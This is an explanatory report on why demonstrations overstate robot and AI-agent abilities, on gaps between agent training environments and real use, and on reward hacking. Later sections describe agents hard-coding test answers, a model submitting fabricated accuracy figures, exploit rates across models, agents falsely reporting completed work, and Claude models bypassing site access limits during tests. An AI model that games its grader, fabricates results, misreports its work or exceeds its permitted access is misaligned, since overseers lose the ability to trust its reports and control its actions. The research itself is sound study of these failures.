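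The twenty-year figure does not carry over to other problems, because it comes from a single history and depends on where the count begins and ends. Counting from the doubts that Harvey and colleagues published in 1992 to Digit's paid work gives more than thirty years. Training in simulation also began to produce working robots at different times for different tasks, starting with those where good behaviour avoids complicated contact or where engineers could measure the machine precisely. It does not yet clearly work for handling soft and slippery objects, so nobody can say how long that stall will last.

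## Why do demonstrations overstate what a system can do?

A demonstration shows what a system did once, usually in conditions its developers chose. Anyone who wants to depend on the system needs to know how often it will succeed in ordinary conditions. Demo bias means overestimating a system's ability by judging it on selected successes in chosen conditions. It doesn't require dishonesty, since most people who film their own work leave out the failures.

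### The best take

Suppose a robot folds a shirt correctly 60% of the time, and its developers film five attempts. The chance that all five fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so 99% of the time the developers will have at least one clean take to publish. In general, n independent attempts by a system with success rate p produce at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True success rate | Chance of a clean take in 1 attempt | In 5 attempts | In 20 attempts |
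|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With five attempts, a robot that succeeds 60% of the time is almost as likely to produce a good film as one that succeeds 95% of the time. Viewers can therefore learn little about the success rate from the film unless they know how many attempts it took.

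Success rates also fall quickly as jobs get longer. If a robot gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time but can't recover from errors, it finishes the job 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A film of only three steps would show no errors 86% of the time. If the developers filmed the whole job five times, they would have an 89% chance of at least one perfect run.

A robot that can recover from its errors is much more likely to finish a long job. If it notices and corrects half of them, it would finish the 20-step job 60% of the time, and if it corrects nine out of ten, it would finish 90% of the time. Viewers can't judge this ability from a film in which nothing goes wrong.

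These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, but real tasks differ in difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, includes results from SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had had a 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved 96% of them within four attempts. The model evidently solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. A developer demonstrating such a system gains more from choosing a task it usually solves than from retrying one it almost never solves.

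### Chosen tasks, simulations and hidden help

Rodney Brooks, an advocate of hand-built controllers and co-founder of the robot company iRobot, has collected examples of demonstrations that relied on favourable tasks and surroundings. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes start-ups that attracted large investments with films of electric air taxis in flight. The aircraft had no people in them, and some of the flights were entirely over water. Brooks also doesn't count a humanoid's dance as practical work if the robot repeats the same moves in unchanging surroundings.

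A film of a simulation shows no physical surroundings at all. Sims's swimming and walking creatures existed only on a computer, as did the galloping soft robots that Cheney's team evolved. Their makers didn't hide this, but a viewer could still take a convincing animation as a sign that a similar machine would soon work. That could be misleading, as with the robot hand from 2019, where one controller did well in simulation but poorly on the real hand.

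In other demonstrations, the robot is real but a person makes its decisions. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, folding a shirt, then added that it could not yet do this autonomously. At a Tesla event that October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests while remote operators controlled much of what they did. At the start of 2026, Brooks wrote that humanoid companies published videos of robots handling objects on their own, but that every in-person demonstration of this skill used remote operators. His claim covers the whole industry, but he does not list the demonstrations it is based on.

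Remote operation shows that the robot's body can make the movements, but not that a program can choose them, which is the harder problem for a controller. It also hides the operator's work, and a robot that needs its own full-time operator saves little labour.

Brooks points out in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that most successful AI products rely on a person somewhere, so human help is not a defect in itself. The Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, for example, has a handle so that its owner can pick it up when it gets stuck. People watching a demonstration, unlike the Roomba's owner, may not know that a person is helping the system.

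### Performance and competence

Even a film of an honest, typical attempt can mislead viewers. They see the system perform one task and may assume it has the wider ability that a person who did the same task would probably have. Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, called this confusing performance with competence.

When a person does one task well, we can usually infer that they can do related ones. Someone who can fold a shirt can almost certainly fold a towel, work in a different room and notice if the shirt is wet. A robot trained on shirts may be able to do none of this, because its abilities depend on what its training covered. The skills that go together in people are therefore a poor guide to what a robot can do.

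Brooks has underestimated language models. In his later essay on three laws of AI, he wrote that they "cannot reason at all", and he cited claims that they could as an example of hype. But GPT-6 Astra has since helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best of 240. When Brooks once asked ChatGPT for programming help, it invented library functions that don't exist. A person who did that would be unlikely to contribute to number theory, so comparing a system with a person can lead an observer to underestimate it as well as overestimate it.

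### From self-driving demonstrations to driverless taxis

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), a program found the centre of the lane from clues in camera images, such as lane markings, ruts and the car ahead. The German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a faster car, which travelled more than 1,050 miles from Germany to Denmark at up to 111 miles per hour, according to Roos's history of self-driving vehicles.

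The American van steered itself for 98% of the distance, but *No Hands Across America!*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, explains that the researchers worked the throttle and brake. They also took the wheel when the road had no lane markings or when low sun and shadows interfered with the program. The trip was on highways with two experts on board, so it did not test how the van would perform alone in a city.

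Pomerleau recalled that the team had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, or between 2005 and 2015. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, eventually provided such a service. It launched a taxi service near Phoenix in late 2018, but New Atlas reports that every car still had a safety driver. In the summer of 2019, the company began carrying a few hundred selected customers without one. Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reports that these customers had signed agreements not to discuss their rides publicly, so outsiders had little independent evidence of how well the cars worked. Waymo opened the driverless service to the general public in Phoenix on 8 October 2020, 25 years after the trip to San Diego (Waymo, 2020).

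Much of the delay came from rare events. Brooks lists blizzards, tumbleweeds and sheets of styrofoam among the things a car may encounter, and a system can drive for days without meeting any of them. In the slide presentation *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) estimates that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time. Adding another nine, to reach 99.99% for example, takes another ten years. This is a rule of thumb from his long career in commercial robotics, and he gives no data to support the exact numbers.

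Executives did worse than the researchers at predicting the date. Brooks kept a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that industry leaders had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. But one of his own forecasts was too pessimistic. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo had something in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", although he objected that it relied on remote staff.

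### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo's service has clearly passed the demonstration stage. At the start of 2026, Brooks thought the company had a good chance of doubling its presence to ten US cities that year. It had reached 14 by 2 September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, Waymo announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could download its app and order a ride (*From the road*, 2026). Later that month, it began adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

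Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from the California regulator's figures that Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Over the third quarter, its cars stopped for help from remote staff about four times per 100 rides, or roughly once every 200 miles. Brooks had written in January that people believed the cars needed such help every few miles. The reported rate is far lower, though it counts stops and may leave out advice that staff gave to moving cars.

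The remote staff matter most when many cars need them at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were dark. They could treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent the staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived together that staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions. A demonstration with a few cars and plenty of staff would not have revealed this problem.

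The service also isn't yet a proven business. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion, but the Alphabet division that contains it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division includes other companies, so Waymo's own loss may be smaller. Hubbard also found that Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove in California.

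### Demonstrations of language-model agents

In March 2024, the start-up Cognition launched Devin, a coding agent it called the first AI software engineer. One launch video showed Devin completing a job from the freelance site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job advertisement and the code. The client had asked for instructions for running a program on a cloud server, and Brown found that Devin had not provided them. Some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written itself. Brown did the job in about 36 minutes, while timestamps in the video suggested that Devin had taken hours.

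Brown examined only one job, but others later tried Devin on a range of work. In January 2025, researchers at the laboratory Answer.AI reported that it had completed three of 20 tasks and failed 14, with unclear results on the other three. Those results are weak evidence of what Devin can do in 2026, because Cognition now runs it on much stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's announcement of Astra includes demonstrations of the model operating a computer. According to a footnote, the clips are edited excerpts and the times shown come from the actual runs, but the footnote doesn't give the number of runs. OpenAI also reports in the announcement that Astra scored 72.6%, counting partial credit for unfinished tasks, on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. Someone who watched only the clips would probably have expected higher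 scores.

Selection also affects reviews by people with early access. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, gave Astra "every practical, real-life task we could think of" and concluded that it was a fully capable AI engineer. Its team described building a dozen tools and running whole systems "in one shot". The successes may all be real, but the team chose the tasks, and it disclosed that it wrote about Astra because OpenAI had been the most generous with trial limits.

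In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, before its launch, to create "the most impressive thing I can share with people". From that prompt alone, the model wrote code that produced a short film with a twist ending, which Mollick considered comparable to a human expert's work. He reports only one attempt, so the film was not picked as the best of several. But his prompt let the model choose its own task, and he notes that developers have concentrated on code and video.

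Mollick then tried tasks the model had not picked. The model turned a small keyboard with coloured lights into a working games console on the first attempt. It also wrote a business plan that would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business. When he asked for a website based on a notoriously difficult literature course, the first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game. The model fixed each problem within minutes after he pointed it out, but it had noticed none of them itself. Someone who saw only the finished site would not know that it depended on his feedback.

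### What a demonstration can prove

A single success refutes the claim that no machine can do something. Some work also needs only one success, and many failures beforehand don't matter if checking the results is easy and reliable. For example, if a model finds a correct proof after 1,000 failed attempts, the proof is as good as one it found immediately, because mathematicians can check it without knowing about the failures. A taxi passenger, however, needs this particular journey to succeed.

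Demonstrations can also lead to useful products that are less ambitious than what was demonstrated. Pomerleau and Jochem used their trip to collect data on different road surfaces. They also founded a company that sold a version of their program to warn lorry drivers when they drifted out of their lane, long before anyone could trust the program to drive alone.

Software can spread much faster than robots because a company doesn't have to manufacture anything to give another customer access to a model, and the customer can try it on their own work immediately. In March 2023, Greg Brockman of OpenAI photographed a hand-drawn sketch of a website during a live demonstration, and GPT-4 wrote code for a working version. OpenAI began offering image input to paying ChatGPT users that September. Astra's release to paying subscribers was due to follow its demonstrations within days.

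In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks warns that even software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption, because businesses are slow to change how they work. His example is Linux, an operating system begun in 1991 that Microsoft adopted only in 2012. But he had also noted that coding assistants evolved rapidly in a single year, and called this real progress in a narrow field. Quick access to a model doesn't guarantee that people will come to depend on it, but it lets them discover the limits of a demonstration much sooner than they could with a robot.

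### What a demonstration should disclose

A viewer can correct for much of demo bias if the developers disclose four things:

- **The number of attempts.** This should include rehearsals and discarded takes, and the developers should say whether they edited the film or sped it up.
- **Who chose the task and surroundings.** A task that an outsider sets on the day is better evidence than one the developers prepared. They should also make clear whether any of it took place in simulation.
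- **All human help.** For a robot, this means remote control and rescues. For an agent, it includes feedback between attempts and any corrections to the finished work.
- **The failure rate.** The developers should measure it on a set of tasks fixed in advance, and report the number of trials.

Some companies already publish failure rates. For example, a potential buyer could learn more from Figure's results for its humanoids in unfamiliar homes than from a film of a neatly made bed.

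A short run of successes is weak evidence of reliability. A system that succeeds on its only attempt could still have a true success rate as low as 5%, since a system that poor would succeed one time in 20. Jakobi's maze robot succeeded 60 times in a row in 1997, which by the same standard rules out a success rate below about 95%. A developer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, in conditions like the customer's, to establish the 99.9% reliability that Brooks expects to take a decade.

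## Do language-model agents face a reality gap of their own?

Language-model agents train in environments that differ from the places where people later use them. An agent may therefore do worse for a customer than its training scores suggest, just as a controller may walk well in a simulator and badly on the robot. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure this gap for agents in the same way as roboticists do for controllers. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, they argue that roboticists have worked on the problem for decades and that agent researchers keep rediscovering parts of it.

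### Four ways for training to differ from use

Liu and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of learning by trial and error. At each step, a system observes its situation and acts, the world responds, and the system may receive a reward. A training environment can misrepresent any of these four elements.

An agent observes mostly text, and the text people write is messier than the text in a training environment. It contains typing mistakes and irrelevant details, and it may be in a language that the training tasks seldom used. Liu and colleagues cite a study that gave agents requests in several languages and checked the inputs they sent to software tools. Agents often understood a Chinese request and chose the right tool, but then filled in a value in Chinese where the tool accepted only English. The error rates were:

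| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

Poor understanding of Chinese is unlikely to be the main cause, because DeepSeek and Qwen come from Chinese companies and still got nearly half of the Chinese requests wrong. All five models also made fewer errors in Igbo, a Nigerian language with far less text to learn from. Igbo uses the Latin alphabet, so a name copied from an Igbo request may be more likely to match what the tool expects. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and later models may make fewer of these mistakes. Developers can also generate practice requests in any language, so this gap should be fairly easy to narrow once they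 know about it.

An agent acts by calling tools, and a call can have a different effect outside training. Training environments tend to offer a few clearly distinct tools, whereas a company may have accumulated dozens that overlap. Suppose an agent learned in training that a tool called "search orders" finds every order. At a company where the tool with that name finds only completed orders, the agent might tell a customer that their current order doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues suggest testing for this by adding tools with the right name but empty or incorrect descriptions.

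Tools may also be less reliable in deployment than in training, where calls often succeed immediately. Real services time out or return only part of the data. If an agent books a flight and receives no confirmation, the booking may still have gone through, and trying again could buy a second ticket. Practice with failed calls during training would teach the agent to check first. It may already have learned this from pretraining, an advantage that evolved controllers lacked.

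Finally, training may reward the wrong thing. A grader often checks only whether the result is correct, while users also care about how long it took and what it cost. If a free tool and a paid tool return the same exchange rate, such a grader gives both choices full marks, so training doesn't teach the agent to prefer the free one. Liu and colleagues report that when researchers deliberately altered agents' tools, changes of this kind, such as hidden fees, reduced performance the most.

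The paper is mainly a research agenda and gives detailed figures only for the language example, so it is more useful for deciding where to look for a gap than for estimating its size.

### What carries over for a coding agent

A coding agent's training environment needs to simulate much less than a robot simulator does. It uses the same compiler that professional programmers use, and its repositories often come from real projects. Code that fails to compile in training would also fail for a user, so an agent should lose little of its skill at writing working code when it moves from training to real use.

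The environment does have to imitate the people who want the code. Most coding tests give the agent a complete description of a bug in one message and score its response. Real requests are often less complete. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant, including how users opened the 13,530 that changed code. Of these, about 53% began with a clear description of the problem and no theory about its cause, and 19% with a clear description and a correct theory. In most of the rest, the user was vague about the problem, mistaken about its cause, or both.

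Wu and colleagues then built a test with bugs from 42 real repositories and a simulated user who behaves in these ways. The user might first complain that an export "looks off", then blame the wrong part of the program, and describe the fault properly only in the third message. The real test software runs after every turn, which consists of one user message and the agent's work in reply. The table gives the four leading agents' results on this test and their scores on 42 other tasks with complete descriptions.

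| Agent | Complete description, one turn | Simulated user, after 1 turn | After 3 turns | After 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.6% | 31.9% | 62.5% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.3% | 25.0% | 66.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.9% | 12.5% | 55.6% | 81.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.5% | 18.1% | 58.3% | 80.6% |

Unclear requests account for only part of the large drop in the first turn, because the two sets of tasks also differ. In 22 of the 72 tasks with a simulated user, the user raised a second bug only after the agent had fixed the first, so an agent had little chance of finishing in one turn.

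For a fairer comparison, the team ran 50 single-bug tasks twice, once with the realistic user and once with a user who was always clear and correct. An agent scored 1 for fixing the bug in the first turn, 0.8 in the second and so on, down to 0 if it had not succeeded after five. With the realistic user, GPT-6 Astra's average fell from 0.656 to 0.580 and Claude Opus 5's from 0.688 to 0.668. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored somewhat lower, while Kimi K3 scored slightly higher. Unclear requests therefore lowered most of these agents' scores, but none of them failed as badly as many evolved controllers did on real robots. Conversation helps here, because an agent can ask what the user meant or wait for a correction, while a robot controller had no one to ask about the floor's friction.

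A vague request can also lead an agent to do too much. In *SWE-DIVE*, Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu (2026) describe an agent that fixed a bug by changing one line when given the full description. With a vague simulated user, it fixed the same bug but rewrote so much other code that ten previously passing tests failed. This was one run with a small, older model, and in a pilot with 11 tasks the agent's success rate was similar for every kind of user.

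An agent may need information that is in neither the repository nor the request. A strange-looking line of code may be there because one important customer relies on it, and perhaps only the person who wrote it remembers that. A colleague may be halfway through rewriting the same file. An environment built from a finished project and its tests leaves out most of this information, so an agent can do well there without learning when to check with somebody.

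### Simulated users

Having agents practise with real people would be slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second language model play the user. This simulated user serves the same purpose as a physics simulator for a walking robot, and it can differ from real users in ways that make the task too easy.

The best evidence comes from τ-bench, which tests an agent on customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent must follow company policy and use tools to change orders or bookings, while a language model plays a customer with a written goal. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers instead. They compared these people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, using the same GPT-5.2 agent.

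The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and with the most favourable ones it succeeded in 77.8%, an overestimate of 14 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulators as an "easy mode" because they were too cooperative. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. A simulated customer might give a name, email address, order number and date in the first message, while a real one might only ask for help with a return. People were also more likely to complain, while simulators often politely tried another approach.

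More capable language models did not reliably imitate customers more realistically. Four models trained specifically to imitate people made the agent look worse than it was, which the researchers attribute to the models' failure to follow the task instructions. The automatic grader also often disagreed with the people, who judged 33% of the conversations it passed to be failures or only partial successes, and 71% of those it failed to be successes.

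Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulation both understated and overstated the success of an older agent, which ran on GPT-4o. They ran each shop task five times with a simulated customer, then chose 18 tasks, three at each level of success from zero to five passes. This selection set the agent's average success rate in simulation at 50%. Its average with people in the United States was 45%, but the gap between simulation and reality was much larger within individual groups of tasks. With people, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39% of the time on tasks it had passed three times out of five.

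Part of the difference on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the team chose them. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time has about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) of failing it five times in a row, so some of the "always failed" tasks were probably within the agent's ability. This doesn't explain the fall from 60% to 39% on the moderate tasks, but each group contained only three tasks, so one unusual task could have had a large effect.

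The agent's score also depended on which model simulated the customer. Seshadri and colleagues ran the same agent on all 115 shop tasks and measured a success rate of 67% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could therefore raise an agent's score by nine points just by changing the simulator.

Simulated customers also represented some groups better than others. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded in 51% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated and real success rates differed by an average of about 12 percentage points for the first group and 20 for the second. A team that relied on the simulation could miss that its agent served some customers much worse than others.

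Both studies used simulated users to test agents, not to train them. Training could widen the gap, because an agent would earn rewards for whatever worked on the simulated users, such as expecting the order number in the first message. Swarm robotics has a precedent in Ligot and Birattari's second simulator, which was useful for testing controllers but lost that advantage when it was used to select them during evolution.

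The findings may not apply equally to other kinds of work. Zhou and colleagues' participants were mostly English speakers in the United States, and they were playing a role rather than trying to recover their own money. The researchers caution that coding, web browsing and other activities each need a separate comparison with people.

### Ways to narrow the gap

Liu and colleagues recommend domain randomisation, which helped robots cope with inaccurate simulators. For agents, this could mean rewording requests, adding typing mistakes, adding tools similar to the existing ones, and making some tool calls fail, without changing what counts as a correct result.

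It is hard to know how much to vary simulated users. Engineers can weigh a robot and randomise its mass around the true figure, but no single figure describes how vague people are. Wu and colleagues used recorded sessions to set how often each kind of user appears and how users change from one message to the next, much as engineers calibrate a simulator before randomising it.

Adjusting a simulated user by hand can make it worse. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the differences they had found between it and people. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. Different groups of people scored 92.7 on the same scale when compared with each other.

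Another approach is to replay real work with a new agent. A recording can't simply be played back, because each of the user's messages responds to what the original agent did. If the user complained that the agent had committed its changes too early, and the new agent waits, the complaint no longer makes sense. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, solve this with a simulated version of the recorded user:

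1. Language models read the recording and list what the user wanted, what would satisfy each request, and what led the user to make it.
2. A new agent starts with the original code and the user's opening request.
3. After each of the agent's turns, a language model judges which requests the agent has satisfied and which have become relevant.
4. A language model then writes the user's next message in the style of the recording.

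The team asked 16 people who use coding agents to each supply one of their sessions and review the replays. The participants marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Some found their simulated selves too formal or too insistent. In a separate check, about half of 178 replays contained at least one request for extra work that the original user never made.

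These replays may still be good enough for comparing agents. Kim and colleagues used them to rank five models, and the result matched a ranking based on real users' sessions on the order of nine of the ten pairs. A ranking from an earlier replay method matched on eight, only one fewer. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish them, many of whom worked on open-source code, so they may not represent programmers inside large companies.

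Training an agent on live use would avoid the need to imitate users. It would work on people's own tasks and learn from whether they accepted the result, corrected it or gave up. Evolutionary roboticists rarely had this option because hardly anyone used their robots, but a popular agent can get feedback from many people every day. Brehme and colleagues cite a study of recorded coding sessions in which users objected to the agent's work in 41% of turns.

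Such reactions are difficult to turn into a reliable score. Kim and colleagues had to assume that users accepted everything they did not object to, although some may have been dissatisfied and said nothing. Each real request also arrives only once, while reinforcement learning usually compares many attempts at the same task. Sessions may contain private code or passwords, and any mistake the agent makes while learning affects a real person.

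Developers can avoid some of these problems by using live sessions to improve the training environment rather than to train the agent directly. Wu and colleagues at Tencent used their company's session records in a similar way to build a test. They took the frequencies of different kinds of request from the records and kept the conversations private.

### When the environment is too real

A controller that evolves in a simulator can crash thousands of times without damaging anything outside the simulator. Language-model agents don't always have this protection. Real tools and websites make their practice more realistic, but can also let an agent affect people outside the project during what its developers regard as a test.

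Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including submitting a form and working around access restrictions. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one of the models had instructions to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. An invented task does no harm on a copy of a website, but on the real site somebody may act on what the model submits.

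A model can be told that it is in a simulation when its surroundings are real. In more serious incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A coding agent can still use a real compiler on a computer with no outside connection, so isolation makes its environment only slightly less realistic. An agent that browses the web will have to practise on copies of websites, which may be out of date, lack some functions or respond differently from the originals.

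## Do language-model agents exploit their graders?

Even a realistic training environment can teach an agent to exploit its grader, much as GenProg's program variants passed their tests by deleting the correct answers. Researchers have found such reward hacking in many language-model agents. Measured rates range from zero to more than three quarters of runs, depending on the task, the model and the definition of reward hacking.

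### How training reinforces a shortcut

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on the following task.

1. The agent has to write a function that calculates the postage for a parcel. A document in the project folder gives the rules, which depend on weight, size and destination.
2. The grader runs the function on three parcels and gives 1 if all three prices are right and 0 otherwise. The test file is in the same folder, so the agent can run the tests as it works.
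3. The model makes ten attempts. In eight, it tries to program the rules, and two of these get all three prices right. In the other two attempts, it opens the test file and writes a function that recognises those three parcels and returns the expected prices.
4. Four of the ten attempts pass, so the average score is 0.4. The training procedure compares each attempt with the average, which makes a pass worth +0.6 and a failure −0.4.
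5. The procedure makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and the choices in below-average attempts less likely.

The two shortcuts add up to +1.2, while the eight honest attempts add up to −1.2 (+1.2 from two passes and −2.4 from six failures). On balance, training moves the model away from programming the rules and towards copying the prices.

A fourth parcel that the agent never sees would reverse this. If both honest solutions price it correctly, the shortcuts fail and the average score falls to 0.2. The honest attempts then add up to +0.4 and the shortcuts to −0.4.

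The honest approach can also catch up without a hidden test, because training reinforces whatever the two correct solutions did right. If the model learns to program the rules correctly every time, both approaches score 1 and training favors neither. The model is therefore most likely to end up using the shortcut when the honest solution is hard.

Training can only reinforce a shortcut that turns up in at least one attempt. Evolution finds exploits through random changes, but a language model can read a test file and work out what would pass. In one case from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction program and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions and inferred that the script never loaded the trained program, so it made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty file. The submission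 passed every automatic check the model could see, and only a hidden recalculation exposed it.

### A boat race without laps

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) followed this process through training in a set of simple grid games. In the games that tested for reward hacking, the agent trained on an observed reward, while a hidden reward measured what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the agent earned points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The designers wanted it to complete laps, but it could also earn points by repeatedly stepping onto one arrow tile and back.

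The researchers trained four small open models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion weights. Before training, all of them did badly on both rewards. Afterwards, the two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 in Boat Race and a hidden reward near 0, because they moved back and forth on one tile. Full laps would have earned an observed reward of roughly 50, more than twice as much. But the models started moving back and forth immediately and never tried a full lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce.

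In another game, a short route crossed a tile that carried a points penalty only when a supervisor was present. The largest model ended with an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. When prompts encouraged the models to explore, they started taking the shortcut later but still took it.

One objection is that nobody had told the models the aim of the game. Çağatan and Zhao also tested a much larger model that they had not trained on the game. Telling it to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22. A version of that model built for longer reasoning reached 48 without being told. Clear instructions and better reasoning can therefore help, and commercial agents usually have more of both than these small models.

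### How often agents take shortcuts

Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on longer jobs, such as finding entries in a large log or making a program run faster. The agent could do every task honestly, but the environment contained shortcuts of a kind common in public tests of agents. In one task, a folder next to the log contained the answers. Thaman recorded every command and used fixed rules to identify exploits.

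The harder versions of the tasks had the same shortcuts, but an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models exploited these versions more often. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Exploit rate on standard tasks | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
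| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models give the best evidence that reinforcement learning encourages exploits. They share a design and pretraining, but V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement. R1-Zero's exploit rate on the standard tasks was more than 20 times V3's. Other parts of their later training also differed, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

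Newer models did much worse on a different test. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with shortcuts planted in the data. In one task, each record came from a source such as a particular device. The number to predict depended partly on the measurements in the record and partly on a fixed amount specific to the device. The same devices appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could improve its public score by looking up each device's average in the training data, but this didn't help on a hidden test with new devices.

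Across three such tasks, the agents' final solutions relied on a shortcut in 57.1% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate (76.1%) and Kimi K2.5 the lowest (20.8%), but Kimi K2.5 recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs.

Some of these shortcuts might be reasonable. A company that will always use the same devices would want an agent to learn their quirks, and in half of the runs the prompt asked only for a high public score. In the other half, the prompt warned against several kinds of shortcut, including learning device quirks. The average shortcut rate was 60.2% without the warning and 54.0% with it. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro used shortcuts somewhat more often with the warning.

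Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 0% on Thaman's standard tasks and Opus 4.6's was 76.1% here, but the two studies counted different behavior. Thaman looked for acts such as reading hidden answers, faking results or altering the checks, whereas Prasad and colleagues counted solutions that relied on misleading patterns in the data. A model may have learned to avoid the first kind of shortcut and still use the second, so the gap doesn't show that Claude became less honest. A low rate on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave on a task that offers different shortcuts.

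### Agents that misreport their work

A user who can't check an agent's work has to rely on its report. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentSWE* by asking coding agents to build or improve other agents from written requirements. When the task was to build a new agent, the coding agent could practise on two example cases, and the researchers then tested the finished agent on six hidden ones.

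In 11 runs, the new agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples by the end of development, but these agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One coding agent had written the answers to its two examples into the program, like the shortcut in the postage task. But reward hacking explains only part of the drop. The hidden cases also covered requirements that the examples left out, and across all the new agents, many runs crashed or ran out of time.

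Wang and colleagues also compared the coding agents' final reports with records of what the agents had done. The records contradicted claims of completed work in 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 reports on attempts to raise an existing agent's score. They contradicted none of the reports in which the agents acknowledged partial failure.

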